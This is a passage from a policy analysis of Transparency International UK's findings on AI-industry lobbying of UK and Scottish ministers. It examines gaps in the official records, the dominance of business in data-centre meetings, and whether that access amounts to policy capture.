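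Discussion of AI in existing meetings probably raised the British count too, but nobody can yet say by how much. Better descriptions of meetings may have added a little more. The Cabinet Office's tighter guidance on descriptions applied from January 2024, and Unlock Democracy's *What’s going on with the Ministerial Transparency Reports?* (2024) found that most ministers followed it, though Oliver Dowden and Kemi Badenoch gave only cursory entries. However, a report summarised by Local Government Lawyer found that descriptions had not become more meaningful over three years.

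Missing lists could also exaggerate the growth. TI-UK reported in August 2020 that four departments had published no data for the first quarter of that year. A similar gap in the 2022 data would make the starting figure too low.

The simplest way to help separate these explanations would be to publish AI's share of all meetings each year, counting AI meetings and all meetings by the same rule. Another would be to follow the same visitors over time. According to Spotlight's data, DSIT ministers met the trade body techUK 27 times, Google 23 times and Google's AI company DeepMind 14 times in the 15 months to June 2024. If such organisations met ministers no more often in 2025 but more of the entries mentioned AI, only the subject of the meetings had changed, whereas a doubling of their total meetings would mean they had gained access.

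Scotland's lobbying register could partly show whether companies drove the rise. It exempts views given on request, so it leaves out many meetings that began with an invitation. A steep year-by-year rise in entries would suggest that lobbyists were pressing harder. For UK ministers, researchers could use freedom of information requests to obtain the invitations and agendas for a random sample of each year's AI meetings. These would show who proposed each meeting and how much of it concerned AI.

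## Contacts that the official record leaves out

TI-UK says the real number of AI-related lobbying engagements is "almost certainly higher" than the almost 500 it found for 2025. That total comes from UK ministers' published meetings and Scottish lobbyists' returns, neither of which include emails or WhatsApp messages. If every contact counts, the claim is safe, because a few emails to ministers about AI that year would make it true.

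It is harder to say how much higher the real figure is, because TI-UK gives no estimate and its total includes meetings that ministers asked for, which a strict count of lobbying would leave out. The EIC agrees that the record is poor. Its 2026 report calls the current system "wholly inadequate", according to Unlock Democracy's *Campaigners welcome blueprint to overhaul Britain’s broken lobbying rules*. Some of the gaps TI-UK lists affect its count much more than others.

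### In-house lobbyists

The UK's statutory register is a poor guide to who lobbies because it leaves out in-house lobbyists. Where the law requires them to register, they usually outnumber consultants. TI-UK reports in its position paper on lobbying that they made up 83 percent of active registrants in Canada and 91 percent in Scotland in 2019–20, and 95 percent in Ireland in 2019.

The lobbying register's omission of in-house staff hardly affects the AI count, because the figures for UK ministers come from departments' lists of meetings. Officials should list a minister's meeting with OpenAI whether or not anyone there has registered, and the technology department listed Maggie Jones's meeting with the company in May 2025. Adding in-house staff to the register in its present form would not help count AI contacts either, because registered lobbyists do not have to give dates or subjects.

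The exclusion matters more for contacts outside meetings. TI-UK's main example is the former prime minister David Cameron's lobbying of the government for Greensill Capital, a finance company. Neither Cameron nor the company had to register, because neither was a paid consultant. Journalists revealed the lobbying.

Opponents of a wider register argue that departments' releases already cover in-house lobbyists. TI-UK replies that the releases cover only the meetings that departments choose to disclose. Each side is right about different contacts, because the releases show an AI company's formal meetings with ministers but not its emails, messages or casual conversations.

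### The 4 percent figure

TI-UK also says that at most 4 percent of the organisations in departments' releases are on the statutory register. The figure comes from its position paper, which used official records from 2020. In its April 2026 submission to the EIC, TI-UK listed the steps that such a comparison requires on a large scale. A researcher has to:

- download and combine every department's lists, and give each attendee a separate row
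- download, clean and combine the entries on the register
- run "fuzzy" matching software, which pairs names that are similar but not identical
- go back and search for each consultant lobbyist by hand.

Departments write the same organisation's name in many different ways, so software that requires a close match will miss genuine pairs. Allowing looser matches might pair a lobbying firm called Harbour Partners with an architects' practice called Harbour and Partners (both names are invented). TI-UK told the EIC that its result was "inconclusive" because the analysis was so difficult. TI-UK's November 2026 article repeats the 4 percent figure without that warning.

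Transparency International UK (2015) had earlier estimated that the register covered less than 4 percent of lobbyists, and Spotlight on Corruption cites that work in its submission to the EIC. The two estimates are close, but both come from TI-UK, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent studies.

The figure would probably be too low even if every consultant lobbyist obeyed the law. Ministers meet manufacturers, universities, charities and many others who represent themselves and so do not have to register. The VAT test also exempts some foreign agencies. Spotlight reports that the Registrar applied this exemption to Global Counsel MENA because it was not based in the UK.

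A missing registration also doesn't mean that a meeting went unrecorded. TI-UK took the organisations in its comparison from the departments' releases, so each had at least one published meeting. The 4 percent figure shows how little the two records overlap, but it can't be used to estimate how many meetings went unrecorded. It doesn't mean that 96 percent of lobbying is hidden, or that the true number of AI engagements is 25 times the published one.

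Some lobbyists appear on the register but not in the releases. An agency that emails a minister to set up a client's meeting has to register, but if only the client attends, the department lists only the client. Spotlight found it almost impossible to get a coherent picture from the two records together, partly because an agency with several clients doesn't have to say which of them a meeting was for.

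The 2020 data also predate the rise in AI lobbying, so they cannot show how many of the AI companies that met ministers in 2025 used registered agencies.

### Messages and phone calls

Guidance issued in March 2023 tells ministers and officials to keep records of government business conducted over WhatsApp, private email and similar channels. The public can request these records under freedom of information law, but departments do not have to publish them. TI-UK's statement that ministers have "no obligation to report" such contacts is therefore right about the published lists.

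Messages from the data analytics company Palantir to Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister, are an example of contact that goes unpublished. *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data* (Campbell, 2026) describes the messages, which were obtained by Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns to end Palantir's NHS contract. The Guardian reported on them three days before TI-UK published its analysis.

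Palantir runs the NHS Federated Data Platform, which the government set up in 2023. Ministers told MPs at the time that the platform would not include GP data, the records held by family doctors. In early February 2026 a senior Palantir executive sent Ahmed a briefing note over WhatsApp. The note called the logic of joining up primary data (GP records) and secondary data "unarguable". It acknowledged that "the politics is not straightforward" because the previous government had ruled out including GP records, and it advised Ahmed to "get ahead of and explain" the issue before opponents could exploit it. The executive also frequently messaged Ahmed's phone to ask for meetings.

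Campbell, Foxglove's advocacy director, calls this privileged access and says Palantir made its case in private because it knew how sensitive the subject was. Campbell's account includes no reply from Palantir or Ahmed. In the company's defence, suppliers often suggest ways to extend systems they already run, and advice to "explain" a change implies that the public would eventually hear about it. The messages are good evidence that Palantir lobbied a minister over WhatsApp, but Campbell does not report that Ahmed acted on the note.

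Palantir's own executive sent the note to Ahmed and did not have to register as a lobbyist. A consultant who sent the same note for the company would normally have had to register and name Palantir as a client. The entry would not have mentioned GP records, but it would have shown that someone was lobbying for Palantir that quarter. If Ahmed agreed to any of the requested meetings, the health department should have listed them, though a search for AI would miss a short description such as "to discuss NHS data".

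The messages date from 2026, so they do not affect TI-UK's figure for 2025. Such contacts would also be difficult to add to the total. One exchange might contain a briefing note, three requests for a meeting and a dozen one-line replies, and a researcher could count it as one engagement or 16. If every message counted, messages would soon far outnumber meetings in the total.

Departments report phone calls unevenly. TI-UK found that more than 400 of the meetings they reported for 2020 were phone calls. The culture department accounted for 126 of them, while many departments, including the Cabinet Office, reported none. Such a large difference in a year of lockdowns suggests that departments were following different rules, though ministers' habits may also have differed. Guidance issued in December 2023 set out which calls count, but a lobbyist's unplanned call to a minister can still go unlisted.

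### Meetings that departments failed to list

Departments sometimes leave out meetings that TI-UK believes the rules already cover. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, met Cameron over drinks and discussed a Greensill app for NHS staff. Hancock reportedly told officials about the meeting, but the department did not publish it. When challenged, a senior minister suggested that such meetings had to be reported only if the discussion was entirely about official business. Liz Truss, as trade secretary, removed records of meetings with the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, on the grounds that they were personal, and later restored them.

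TI-UK counted at least 27 lobbying scandals between 2010 and 2020 that revealed important information missing from the official disclosures. They show that the disclosures depend on ministers telling their officials about a conversation and on the department then publishing it. The scandals can't be used to estimate how often departments leave out meetings about AI, because they all predate the period of TI-UK's comparison and include only omissions that somebody discovered.

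### Special advisers and officials

Special advisers do not have to declare meetings with technology companies, yet they can greatly influence whom a minister sees. Spotlight calls them "gateways to their ministers".

Varun Chandra, Keir Starmer's chief business adviser, held 16 meetings with senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* summarises the Guardian's investigation, which took 12 months of freedom of information requests. Notes of the meetings suggest that executives from Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised AI, data centres and AI Growth Zones, where the government intends to speed up planning permission and help with energy costs. At least four meetings covered changes to regulation.

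Chandra also helped companies reach the prime minister. He offered to help Siobhan Wilson, the head of Oracle's UK business, meet Starmer, and helped prepare for Starmer to meet Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. If a prime minister holds an official meeting after an introduction like this, the Cabinet Office should publish a record of it, but the record will not show that an adviser had already spoken to the company.

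Rose Zussman of TI-UK said the meetings should be treated as lobbying. A Downing Street spokesperson replied that meeting businesses was "a core and entirely expected part" of Chandra's job, and that Chandra had helped secure a trade deal with the United States and record American investment. That is a good reason to hold the meetings, but it doesn't explain why they should be harder to discover than a minister's. The Cabinet Office refused to disclose Chandra's meetings with other companies, calling the request "vexatious" and too burdensome to answer, although Eastern Eye notes that civil servants record advisers' meetings.

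TI-UK's analysis includes none of Chandra's 16 meetings. Adding them would raise its total of 490 by only about 3 percent, even if they had all been about AI and taken place in 2025. However, they involve only one adviser and six companies. Nobody has published a comparable list for every special adviser, and the combined number of meetings could be much larger.

TI-UK's total also leaves out civil servants' meetings. Researchers could add the published ones that mention AI, but most directors do not have to publish theirs. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, the EIC's predecessor, wanted the releases to cover less senior civil servants too. TI-UK agrees, and says much of the influence over policy lies below the level of permanent secretary.

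### Phone calls, officials and late returns in Scotland

Scottish lobbyists have to report a video call with a minister or MSP, but TI-UK says they do not have to report the same call if the camera is off. It calls this the "Zoom loophole". The Act refers to equipment meant to let both sides see and hear each other, so a video call arguably still qualifies when somebody switches off the camera. Ordinary phone calls are exempt, though, so a lobbyist can avoid the register by phoning instead.

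TI-UK says the rule puts Scotland out of step with Ireland, Canada, the United States and the rest of the UK. The comparison with the rest of the UK slightly overstates Westminster's transparency. The UK register covers phone calls only when consultants make them, and a consultant's entry does not show that a particular call took place. If an AI company's own head of policy briefly phoned one minister in London and another in Edinburgh, neither call would normally appear in a public record.

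Meetings with civil servants are a larger gap. TI-UK says the Scottish rules don't cover meetings with any senior civil servant except the permanent secretary. A data centre developer could therefore hold talks with planning or energy officials for months without reporting the meetings, as long as no minister, MSP or special adviser took part.

Lobbying of government agencies can be just as hard to track. On 25 November, the investigative news site The Ferret reported that the Scottish Government's international arm had talked to developers about building AI data centres (Dobson, 2026, *A Scottish Government agency held talks with developers*). Emails show that the agency asked for the talks to be kept private before a secrecy agreement was signed. The Scottish Act does not cover lobbying of agency staff, so talks with them alone would not appear on the register.

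An agency trying to attract investment has ordinary reasons for discretion. A developer may not want competitors or landowners to know which sites it is considering, and might invest elsewhere if the details leaked. The agency may also have been trying to persuade the developer, in which case "lobbying" would be the wrong word for part of the talks. But residents near a proposed site have an interest in learning about it before the important decisions are made, and here the public body requested the secrecy. A register based on lobbyists' own returns would show such talks only if the law also covered contact with the agency.

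TI-UK also complains that lobbyists in Scotland report only every six months, so ministers may have made a decision before the public learns who spoke to them. The UK releases are not much faster, but neither delay affects the figure for 2025.

### How missing contacts affect the growth figure

Missing contacts make the published totals too low, but they distort the growth figure only if the share of contacts recorded changed between 2022 and 2025.

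The table below uses recorded totals of 42 for 2022 and 500 (rounded up from "almost 500") for 2025 throughout. The shares are invented.

| Share recorded in 2022 | Share recorded in 2025 | All contacts in 2022 | All contacts in 2025 | True multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 105 | 1,250 | About 12 |
| 20% | 40% | 210 | 1,250 | About 6 |
| 40% | 20% | 105 | 2,500 | About 24 |

The true multiple is the published multiple times the share of contacts recorded in 2022, divided by the share recorded in 2025. In the first row, three-fifths of contacts are missing in both years, so the true multiple is the same as the published one. In the second row, recording improved, and better records account for half of the published multiple. In the third row, recording got worse, so the published figures understate the growth.

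TI-UK may therefore be right that the real number of engagements is higher, even if the real rise is smaller than elevenfold. There is little evidence on how recording changed, though some of it suggests improvement. The December 2023 guidance on calls and remote meetings came midway through the period, so departments may have listed some conversations in 2025 that they would have left out in 2022. Publication also became more punctual from late 2024, according to Local Government Lawyer's summary of a report for the EIC by Spotlight, TI-UK and Unlock Democracy. This does not affect the totals once all the data are out, but departments that publish on time may also be more careful about completeness. Even so, the report found "enormous room for improvement".

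If lobbyists moved more of their conversations onto WhatsApp between 2022 and 2025, the recorded rise could understate the real one. TI-UK told the EIC that evidence to the Covid-19 inquiry suggested informal messaging was common across government, and that there was little outside evidence of any change since. If ministers used it about as much in 2025 as in 2022, both years' totals would be too low, but the elevenfold figure would be little affected.

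The Palantir and Chandra cases do not show whether the hidden share of lobbying rose or fell, because nobody has published a similar search of ministers' messages or advisers' diaries for 2022. Both cases concern contacts from late 2024 onwards and came to light in 2026. Journalists and campaigners had more reason to ask about AI companies by then, so the cases may reflect closer scrutiny rather than more hidden lobbying.

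Better recording is very unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the true number of contacts had stayed the same, the recorded share would have had to rise almost twelvefold, for instance from 8 percent in 2022 to 95 percent in 2025. New guidance on phone calls could not plausibly have done that, especially since departments were already publishing ministers' formal meetings in 2022. Even if the recorded share had doubled, which would be a large change in three years, the true number of contacts would still have risen sixfold.

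## Whose views ministers hear on AI

The full title of TI-UK's article says that AI lobbying rose "while communities are shut out". This is a claim that access is imbalanced, meaning that some of the people a decision affects reach the decision-maker much more often, or much earlier, than others. The elevenfold rise isn't evidence of this, because the extra meetings could have been with anyone.

Researchers can measure balance by the share of meetings each kind of visitor gets, the share of visiting organisations of each kind, or the share of positions argued, and the results can differ widely. If a minister meets one AI company alone four times and holds one roundtable with six hospital charities, the company has 80 percent of the meetings but is only one of seven organisations. If all six charities want more AI in cancer screening, every visitor has argued for more AI, although most of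 them are not businesses.

### What lobbyists argued in Scotland

TI-UK measured positions in Scotland, where lobbyists describe their purpose at some length. It sorted the 103 AI-related meetings with Scottish ministers and MSPs since 2022 by what the lobbyist had put forward:

| Category | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Advocated more use of AI, or more infrastructure for it | 63% | 65 |
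| Discussed the risks of AI | 9% | 9 |
| Neutral | 28% | 29 |

The top category is a position, but the one below it is only a topic. A software company might discuss the risk of AI systems leaking patient data with an MSP in order to sell a product that prevents it. TI-UK gives no rule for coding a meeting that fits both categories. The three shares add up to 100 percent, so each meeting seems to have received a single code, even if the lobbyist wanted both more AI in schools and stricter rules on pupils' data.

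If risks also came up in ten of the 65 meetings coded as advocacy, then they came up in 19 meetings in total, or 18 percent. But the coding would have to be very poor to hide an even split between advocacy and risk, because TI-UK would have to have miscoded about 28 risk meetings as advocacy.

The register's exemptions are a more serious problem, because residents and unpaid campaigners who oppose a data centre often don't have to report their meetings, while the developer's paid lobbyist does. The 9 percent therefore probably understates how often MSPs hear about the risks of AI. The percentages also combine ministers with ordinary MSPs, so they don't show what Scottish ministers heard.

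Researchers can't repeat the exercise with the UK government's lists of meetings, because the lists rarely record what visitors argued for. A researcher could guess a visitor's argument from their name, but that would only measure who attended.

### Who met ministers about data centres

TI-UK's evidence on UK ministers comes from another group's research, which covers only data centres. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published on 27 October 2026, examines who met ministers and top officials about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026, while the government was developing its AI Growth Zones. The group searched the meeting lists of 11 departments, according to *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (Smoke, 2026), an investigation for the left-wing outlet Novara Media. The group also sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies over 12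 months, according to *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage.

| | Ministers | Permanent secretaries and directors general |
|---|---|---|
| Share of data centre meetings that were with business | 84% | 95% |
| Community groups met | 2 | 0 |
| Environmental organisations met | 0 | 0 |

The ministers' 84 percent includes trade associations. The officials' 95 percent comes from *Zoned by the Applicants* by EuropeanPowell (2026), who writes a newsletter critical of the zones and advised Spotlight on the report. The officials' remaining meetings were all with regulators.

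TI-UK quotes another figure from the same research, that 79 percent of the organisations lobbying on data centres were businesses. EuropeanPowell gives it as 79.3 percent and adds that ministers met 137 businesses, which were represented 242 times. The percentage seems to count appearances, because 242 is 79.3 percent of 305, whereas 137 is not 79.3 percent of any whole number of organisations. The share of distinct organisations that were businesses could be higher or lower.

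Academics made up 3 percent, and think tanks and research institutions 3.6 percent. Ministers had one meeting with a trade union.

The dates of these meetings support the campaigners' case better than the percentages do. The research institutes and the Trades Union Congress (TUC) met ministers on 9 January 2025, two working days before the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which recommended the zones. Talks that late can hardly have changed much in the plan. In the three months before the government's November 2025 paper on delivering the zones, ministers met 30 outside organisations or individuals about AI infrastructure, all of them businesses. Ministers met the two community groups only after deciding to put zones in their areas. One of them, the Chapelhall Community Development Group, met the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, on 29 January 2026, the day the government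 announced the Lanarkshire zone.

Spotlight also obtained minutes of ministers' meetings with the chip companies Nvidia and Arm, the data centre company CoreWeave, and two investors in British sites, Nscale and Brookfield. According to EuropeanPowell, the minutes do not mention local or environmental issues. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials redacted the minutes, some heavily, before releasing them.

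In *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’*, Barber (2026) quotes Kamila Kingstone, who wrote the report with Susan Hawley, as seeing "a solid in-built bias towards the interests of corporations". The findings fit that description for data centres, but TI-UK's headline is about AI as a whole. On other AI questions, ministers also met groups with complaints about the industry, including record companies, news publishers and the TUC. Unlike most people who live near a proposed data centre, though, these organisations have paid staff who know how to get a meeting.

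### How unusual the business share is

Earlier research by Spotlight gives a baseline for meetings on all subjects. *Levelling the playing field* (Havenhand and Hawley, 2025) classified everyone listed as meeting ministers and senior officials in six economic departments between January 2019 and June 2024. Businesses made up 82.6 percent of those listed, and civil society and consumer groups, academics and unions together made up 8.2 percent.

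| Department | Business | Civil society and consumer groups | Academics | Unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and Trade | 92.4% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Treasury | 86.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Energy Security and Net Zero | 86.2% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | 81.6% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (closed in 2023) | 80.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
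| Cabinet Office | 76.5% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

By this standard, the 79 percent for data centres is ordinary. It is slightly below the 83.2 percent for DSIT ministers before the election and far below the business department's 92.4 percent (6,828 of 7,392 attendances). The comparison is rough, since the earlier study counts trade bodies as businesses and the 79 percent may not. But it gives no sign that AI companies crowded out other visitors more than banks or energy companies do. Ministers can say they treated data centres like any other economic subject, though Spotlight would answer that this usual treatment is what is wrong with economic policy.

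The comparison with Labour's first months in office is less flattering for the government. Between July and September 2024, the business share fell to 69.4 percent at DSIT and 80.8 percent at the business department, where the unions' share rose from 0.4 to 6.7 percent. One quarter under new ministers may not be typical, but it suggests that the same government could meet a wider range of people than it later met about data centres.

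Before the election, businesses made up only 63.9 percent of the outsiders who met DSIT's senior officials, and eight of the ten organisations those officials met most were charities, universities, academies or research institutes. On data centres, 95 percent of top officials' meetings across government were with businesses. The 63.9 percent figure counts attendances and the 95 percent figure counts meetings, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. These officials are the civil servants best placed to give ministers a second opinion, yet they seem to have heard from an even narrower group than ministers did.

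### Other routes to a decision

Meeting a minister is only one way to influence policy, and most people never do it. If communities could make their case through consultations, councils, MPs or the planning system, describing them as "shut out" would be too strong.

#### Consultations

When Spotlight published its report, the government had held no national public consultation on AI Growth Zones or on AI data centres generally. It opened one the next day. The *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) sets out how ministers would decide applications for the largest projects, and anyone can respond until 8 January 2027. The department particularly wants to hear from communities that have data centres or may get them. The consultation was part of that autumn's Budget, so the report is unlikely to have prompted it.

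The consultation covers less than campaigners wanted. It applies only to England, while three of the five growth zones are in Scotland or Wales. It also asks how ministers should judge individual projects, but the government has already chosen the zones.

Pownall's parliamentary petition, *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, published on 26 October, asked for a broader consultation that would consider pausing or halting expansion. Within three days it had passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response, and it later reached 39,000, according to Orwell (2026) in *UK Government Rejects National Consultation on Environmental Impact of AI Data Centres*. The government refused on 23 November, saying that individual planning applications were the place to assess environmental effects and pointing to the consultation already under way.

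Open consultations draw a different mix of people than meetings do. In the Treasury consultations between 2019 and 2024 for which Havenhand and Hawley could classify the respondents, businesses sent 51 percent of the responses, compared with a business share of 86.5 percent in the Treasury's meetings. Members of the public sent 21 percent and civil society groups only 6 percent. Several of the most frequent business respondents were also among the Treasury's most frequent visitors.

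#### Councils

The government invited regional and local authorities, along with industry, to propose sites for growth zones in February 2025 and opened formal applications that April, according to its notice *AI Growth Zones* (2025). Apart from any applications, five of the ten affected local authorities and devolved governments had no contact with DSIT's ministers or top officials before the government designated their areas, EuropeanPowell writes. Two more had a brief email exchange, and a Welsh Government minister had a 15-minute video call.

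A council's application also doesn't show that its residents consent. Spotlight on Corruption found no independent local consultation in any of the chosen areas. Developers ran the only consultations. QTS sent out 115,000 leaflets in the North East, and in Bridgend, Vantage asked people why they thought data centres were important to Wales, which assumed that they did think so.

#### MPs and committees

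MPs have taken up the subject, mostly after the main decisions were made. The Commons Environmental Audit Committee accepted evidence until 6 April 2026, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Two Scottish Parliament committees have been examining very large data centres. Winskel and MacIver (2026) sent them evidence on behalf of the UK Energy Research Centre in *Consultation Response*.

On 4 December 2026 a new Commons committee, with MPs from seven existing committees, asked for evidence on the draft policy statement on data centres. UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026) lists the committee's questions, which include whether host communities would benefit and how well the government has consulted. The deadline is 21 December. A trade association with a policy team can prepare a response in 17 days more easily than a village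 group that meets once a month.

#### Planning objections

Residents have most power over individual data centre sites. They can object to a planning application, and councillors who want to be re-elected have a reason to listen. But *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, describes two recent limits on that power in England. Councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and developers can opt for a procedure in which the secretary of state decides instead of the council.

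Ministers could already overrule a council. In Iver, Buckinghamshire, the council refused permission for a 90-megawatt data centre on Green Belt land, but Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, approved it. The campaign groups Foxglove and Global Action Plan, represented by the solicitors Leigh Day, took the government to court (Leigh Day, 2025). In January 2026, three days before a hearing, the government admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the approval should be quashed, according to Leigh Day. It had wrongly decided that the project needed no environmental impact assessment. The objectors won, but they needed two national organisations and a law firm. A successful objection also decides only one site and leaves national policy unchanged.

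#### Less senior officials

Environmental groups could also have spoken to civil servants below the level that Spotlight examined. In July 2026 DSIT told Smoke, on condition that the remark was not attributed, that it had engaged with environmental organisations, including by correspondence and at conferences. Smoke asked for a list under freedom of information law. DSIT refused two requests, saying even checking whether it held the information would exceed the legal limit on staff time.

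Smoke then asked 20 large environmental organisations whether the government had consulted them before it announced the policy in January 2025. Nine replied, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the RSPB, and all said no. This makes DSIT's claim doubtful but does not disprove it. Eleven did not reply, and an official might count hearing a charity's speech at a conference as engagement when the charity would not call it consultation. But a department that had seriously sought these groups' views should have been able to name one of them.

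Communities therefore had several ways to speak, and some people in government and Parliament would listen. "Shut out" is still a fair description of what happened at senior levels before the government settled its growth zone policy and chose the sites. Most of the other routes opened later or dealt with one building at a time.

### What fair access would require

In the government's defence, a spokesperson told the Guardian that ministers meet data centre companies to make sure their projects bring jobs and local benefits, use clean power and use water responsibly, according to Bot Mutiny. On this view, ministers may use a meeting with a company to press the public's case. The spokesperson also said that local planning deals with community benefits for most sites, and that councils hosting data centres in England's growth zones will keep all the extra business rates they generate.

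Industry can also argue that ministers need information that only companies can give them, such as how much electricity a site will draw, how it will be cooled and what would make an investor choose another country. Companies also have their own reasons to care about local opinion. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Datacentre Taskforce Warns of Protests* (2026), a taskforce including Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco warned ministers in October 2026 that Britain had about 12 months to win public consent or face protests that could threaten construction. The taskforce asked for councils to keep more of the tax revenue. Residents might well welcome that, but a company that wants to build is unlikely to tell a minister that a site should not be developed.

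Companies' knowledge is also a reason to seek a second opinion. EuropeanPowell reports that the government promised 5,000 jobs from the North East zone and that DSIT later acknowledged the estimate came from the developer. DSIT used the same figure for South Wales and scaled it down to 3,400 for Lanarkshire. Clark and colleagues give a figure of 400 permanent on-site jobs for the £10 billion campus in Blyth, in the North East. The 5,000 figure may be defensible if it includes construction and supplier jobs, but someone without a stake in the project should have checked it before ministers repeated it.

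Official bodies have long accepted that access should be fair, but have not said what ratio of meetings would meet that standard. In 2013 the Committee on Standards in Public Life wanted guidance telling office-holders to consider, after any meeting, "whether a balance of views should be obtained". The OECD's lobbying principles call for "fair and equitable access" for everyone with a stake in a policy. Havenhand and Hawley, who quote both, say such recommendations have gone unheeded.

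A better test of access than equal numbers of meetings is whether each group with a lot to lose got a hearing before the decision, from somebody able to change it. Twenty developers may have twenty sites with different power needs, and a minister can learn something from each, while one well-prepared environmental group could cover the national worries about water and emissions in an hour. Growth zone policy could have passed this test even with 84 percent of meetings going to business. It failed because ministers met no environmental groups and met the two community groups too late.

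Inviting a few charities would not be enough to pass the test. Friends of the Earth does not speak for the residents of Chapelhall, some of whom will want the jobs, and a council may want the business rates more than its residents do. Spotlight on Corruption recommends that departments publish plans for whom they will consult, meet community and environmental groups alongside industry, and find new ways for the public to take part. It says that Germany, Canada and Ireland consulted widely on their national data centre strategies and got stronger environmental requirements as a result. Spotlight also wants a pause on new data centres, but a minister could accept its advice on access without agreeing to the pause.

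The government says of environmental groups and communities that it "welcome[s] opportunities to hear their views", which leaves them to ask for a meeting. But it invited Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business to join the AI Energy Council, which it set up to consider how clean energy could power AI. DSIT confirmed that it had invited no environmental organisation.

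## Whether access to ministers becomes influence over policy

Unequal access would matter much less if it made no difference to what governments decided. Transparency International UK argues that ministers who mostly hear from people who stand to gain from AI are likely to have a skewed understanding of its risks, and that policy may then serve vested interests instead of the public. In steps, the argument is:

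1. Ministers hear mostly from those who gain from AI.
2. What ministers hear shapes what they believe.
3. What ministers believe shapes policy.
4. So policy risks serving those who gain from AI.

The conclusion is that there is a risk, so it could be true even if no company has yet changed a government decision. The size of the risk depends on how far each step in the argument is true.

### From what ministers hear to what they decide

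Business accounted for 84 percent of ministers' meetings on data centres, which is good evidence that ministers hear mostly from those who stand to gain on that subject. The evidence is weaker for AI as a whole, because record companies, publishers and unions also got meetings. Ministers also learn about AI from newspapers, constituents, other MPs and their own officials. A minister who meets ten developers in a month may also read regularly about protests against data centres. The meeting lists don't cover these other sources, although a news story rarely gives a minister as much detail as a company can in half an hour.

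It is harder to show that what ministers hear changes their beliefs, because nobody records those beliefs before and after a meeting. The government's job figures for AI Growth Zones are the easiest claims to trace. Foxglove traced a claim of 4,000 new jobs at Cambois, in the North East, to the local council, which had got it from the developer, QTS. According to EuropeanPowell, the government reused the developer's figures for other zones but commissioned an outside estimate from Oxford Economics for North Wales. It could therefore have commissioned outside estimates for the other zones too.

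These figures show that a developer's estimate ended up in government announcements, but not that ministers believed it or that it persuaded them to create the zones. A minister launching a zone wants an impressive number and may not check its source carefully.

*Starmer’s race to AI-fy public services* (2025), by the campaign group The Citizens, gives an example closer to policymaking. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, invited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to "sense check" the government's AI policy. The Citizens knew of no similar invitation to anyone in civil society. In Kyle's defence, officials need knowledge that only companies have. Someone drafting a safety rule for advanced models has to know how developers test them, and Hassabis could quickly spot a rule that wouldn't work. But asking him to check the whole policy also invites his opinion on how strict it should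 be, and DeepMind has an interest in the answer. The invitation doesn't show that Hassabis's answer changed anything.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan shows how quickly one person's views can become policy. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised the government without pay, wrote the plan, and ministers accepted all its recommendations on the day they published it. Persuading a minister is valuable to a company, but it doesn't usually settle the outcome. The Treasury may refuse the money, a party may rebel, and objectors may go to court, as they did over the data centre in Iver.

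A policy that a company asked for may still be good for the public. A faster grid connection makes money for a developer and may bring work to a town that wants it. To show that a policy serves vested interests, a critic has to show both that a company gained and that the public lost something.

### Ministers who already favour AI

Ministers may meet AI companies because they already want more AI. In the UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, ministers wrote that their ambitions for data centres "are not deliverable unless we peel back regulatory frictions". The government needs companies to build the data centres, and it invited industry and councils to propose sites. Scottish Enterprise's *Green Datacentres Programme Update*, a briefing for Scotland's deputy first minister, likewise recommends that public bodies and industry keep working together to attract investment in data centres.

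If ministers were already enthusiastic about AI, they might have met companies often and adopted policies that suit them even if no company had changed their minds. The dates help to distinguish this from the effect of lobbying. Meetings about growth zones in the spring of 2025 couldn't have caused the decision to create the zones, which the government had announced in January. They could still have influenced where the zones went, how soon the sites got electricity and what developers had to offer local people in return. These details are worth a lot to a developer, and a friendly minister may be easier to persuade about them than a hostile one.

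Ministers' existing enthusiasm for AI also doesn't remove the risk TI-UK raises. A minister who favours AI and mostly meets people who agree is less likely to discover a mistake. According to Spotlight on Corruption, the government's Sustainability Working Group on AI has no environmental groups among its members and met only once between January 2025 and July 2026. Ministers may have neglected sustainability without any lobbying from companies, because they cared more about getting data centres built.

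### Policy capture and the FAccT study

Policy capture occurs when public decisions consistently or repeatedly favour a narrow or vested interest over the public interest, so a single decision in a company's favour is not enough. Similarly, one academic definition of "regulatory capture", a closely related term, applies only when regulators "consistently" adopt the policies that regulated companies favour. Havenhand and Hawley argue that fairer access would reduce the risk of policy capture in Britain.

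Birhane, Angius and colleagues quote that definition in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study they presented at the 2026 FAccT conference, an academic meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They list 27 mechanisms by which AI companies might bring about capture, grouped into five categories.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
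| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials taking jobs with companies, or owning shares in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Dominant companies setting standards for everyone else |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws |
| Influence on knowledge and public debate | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down harms |

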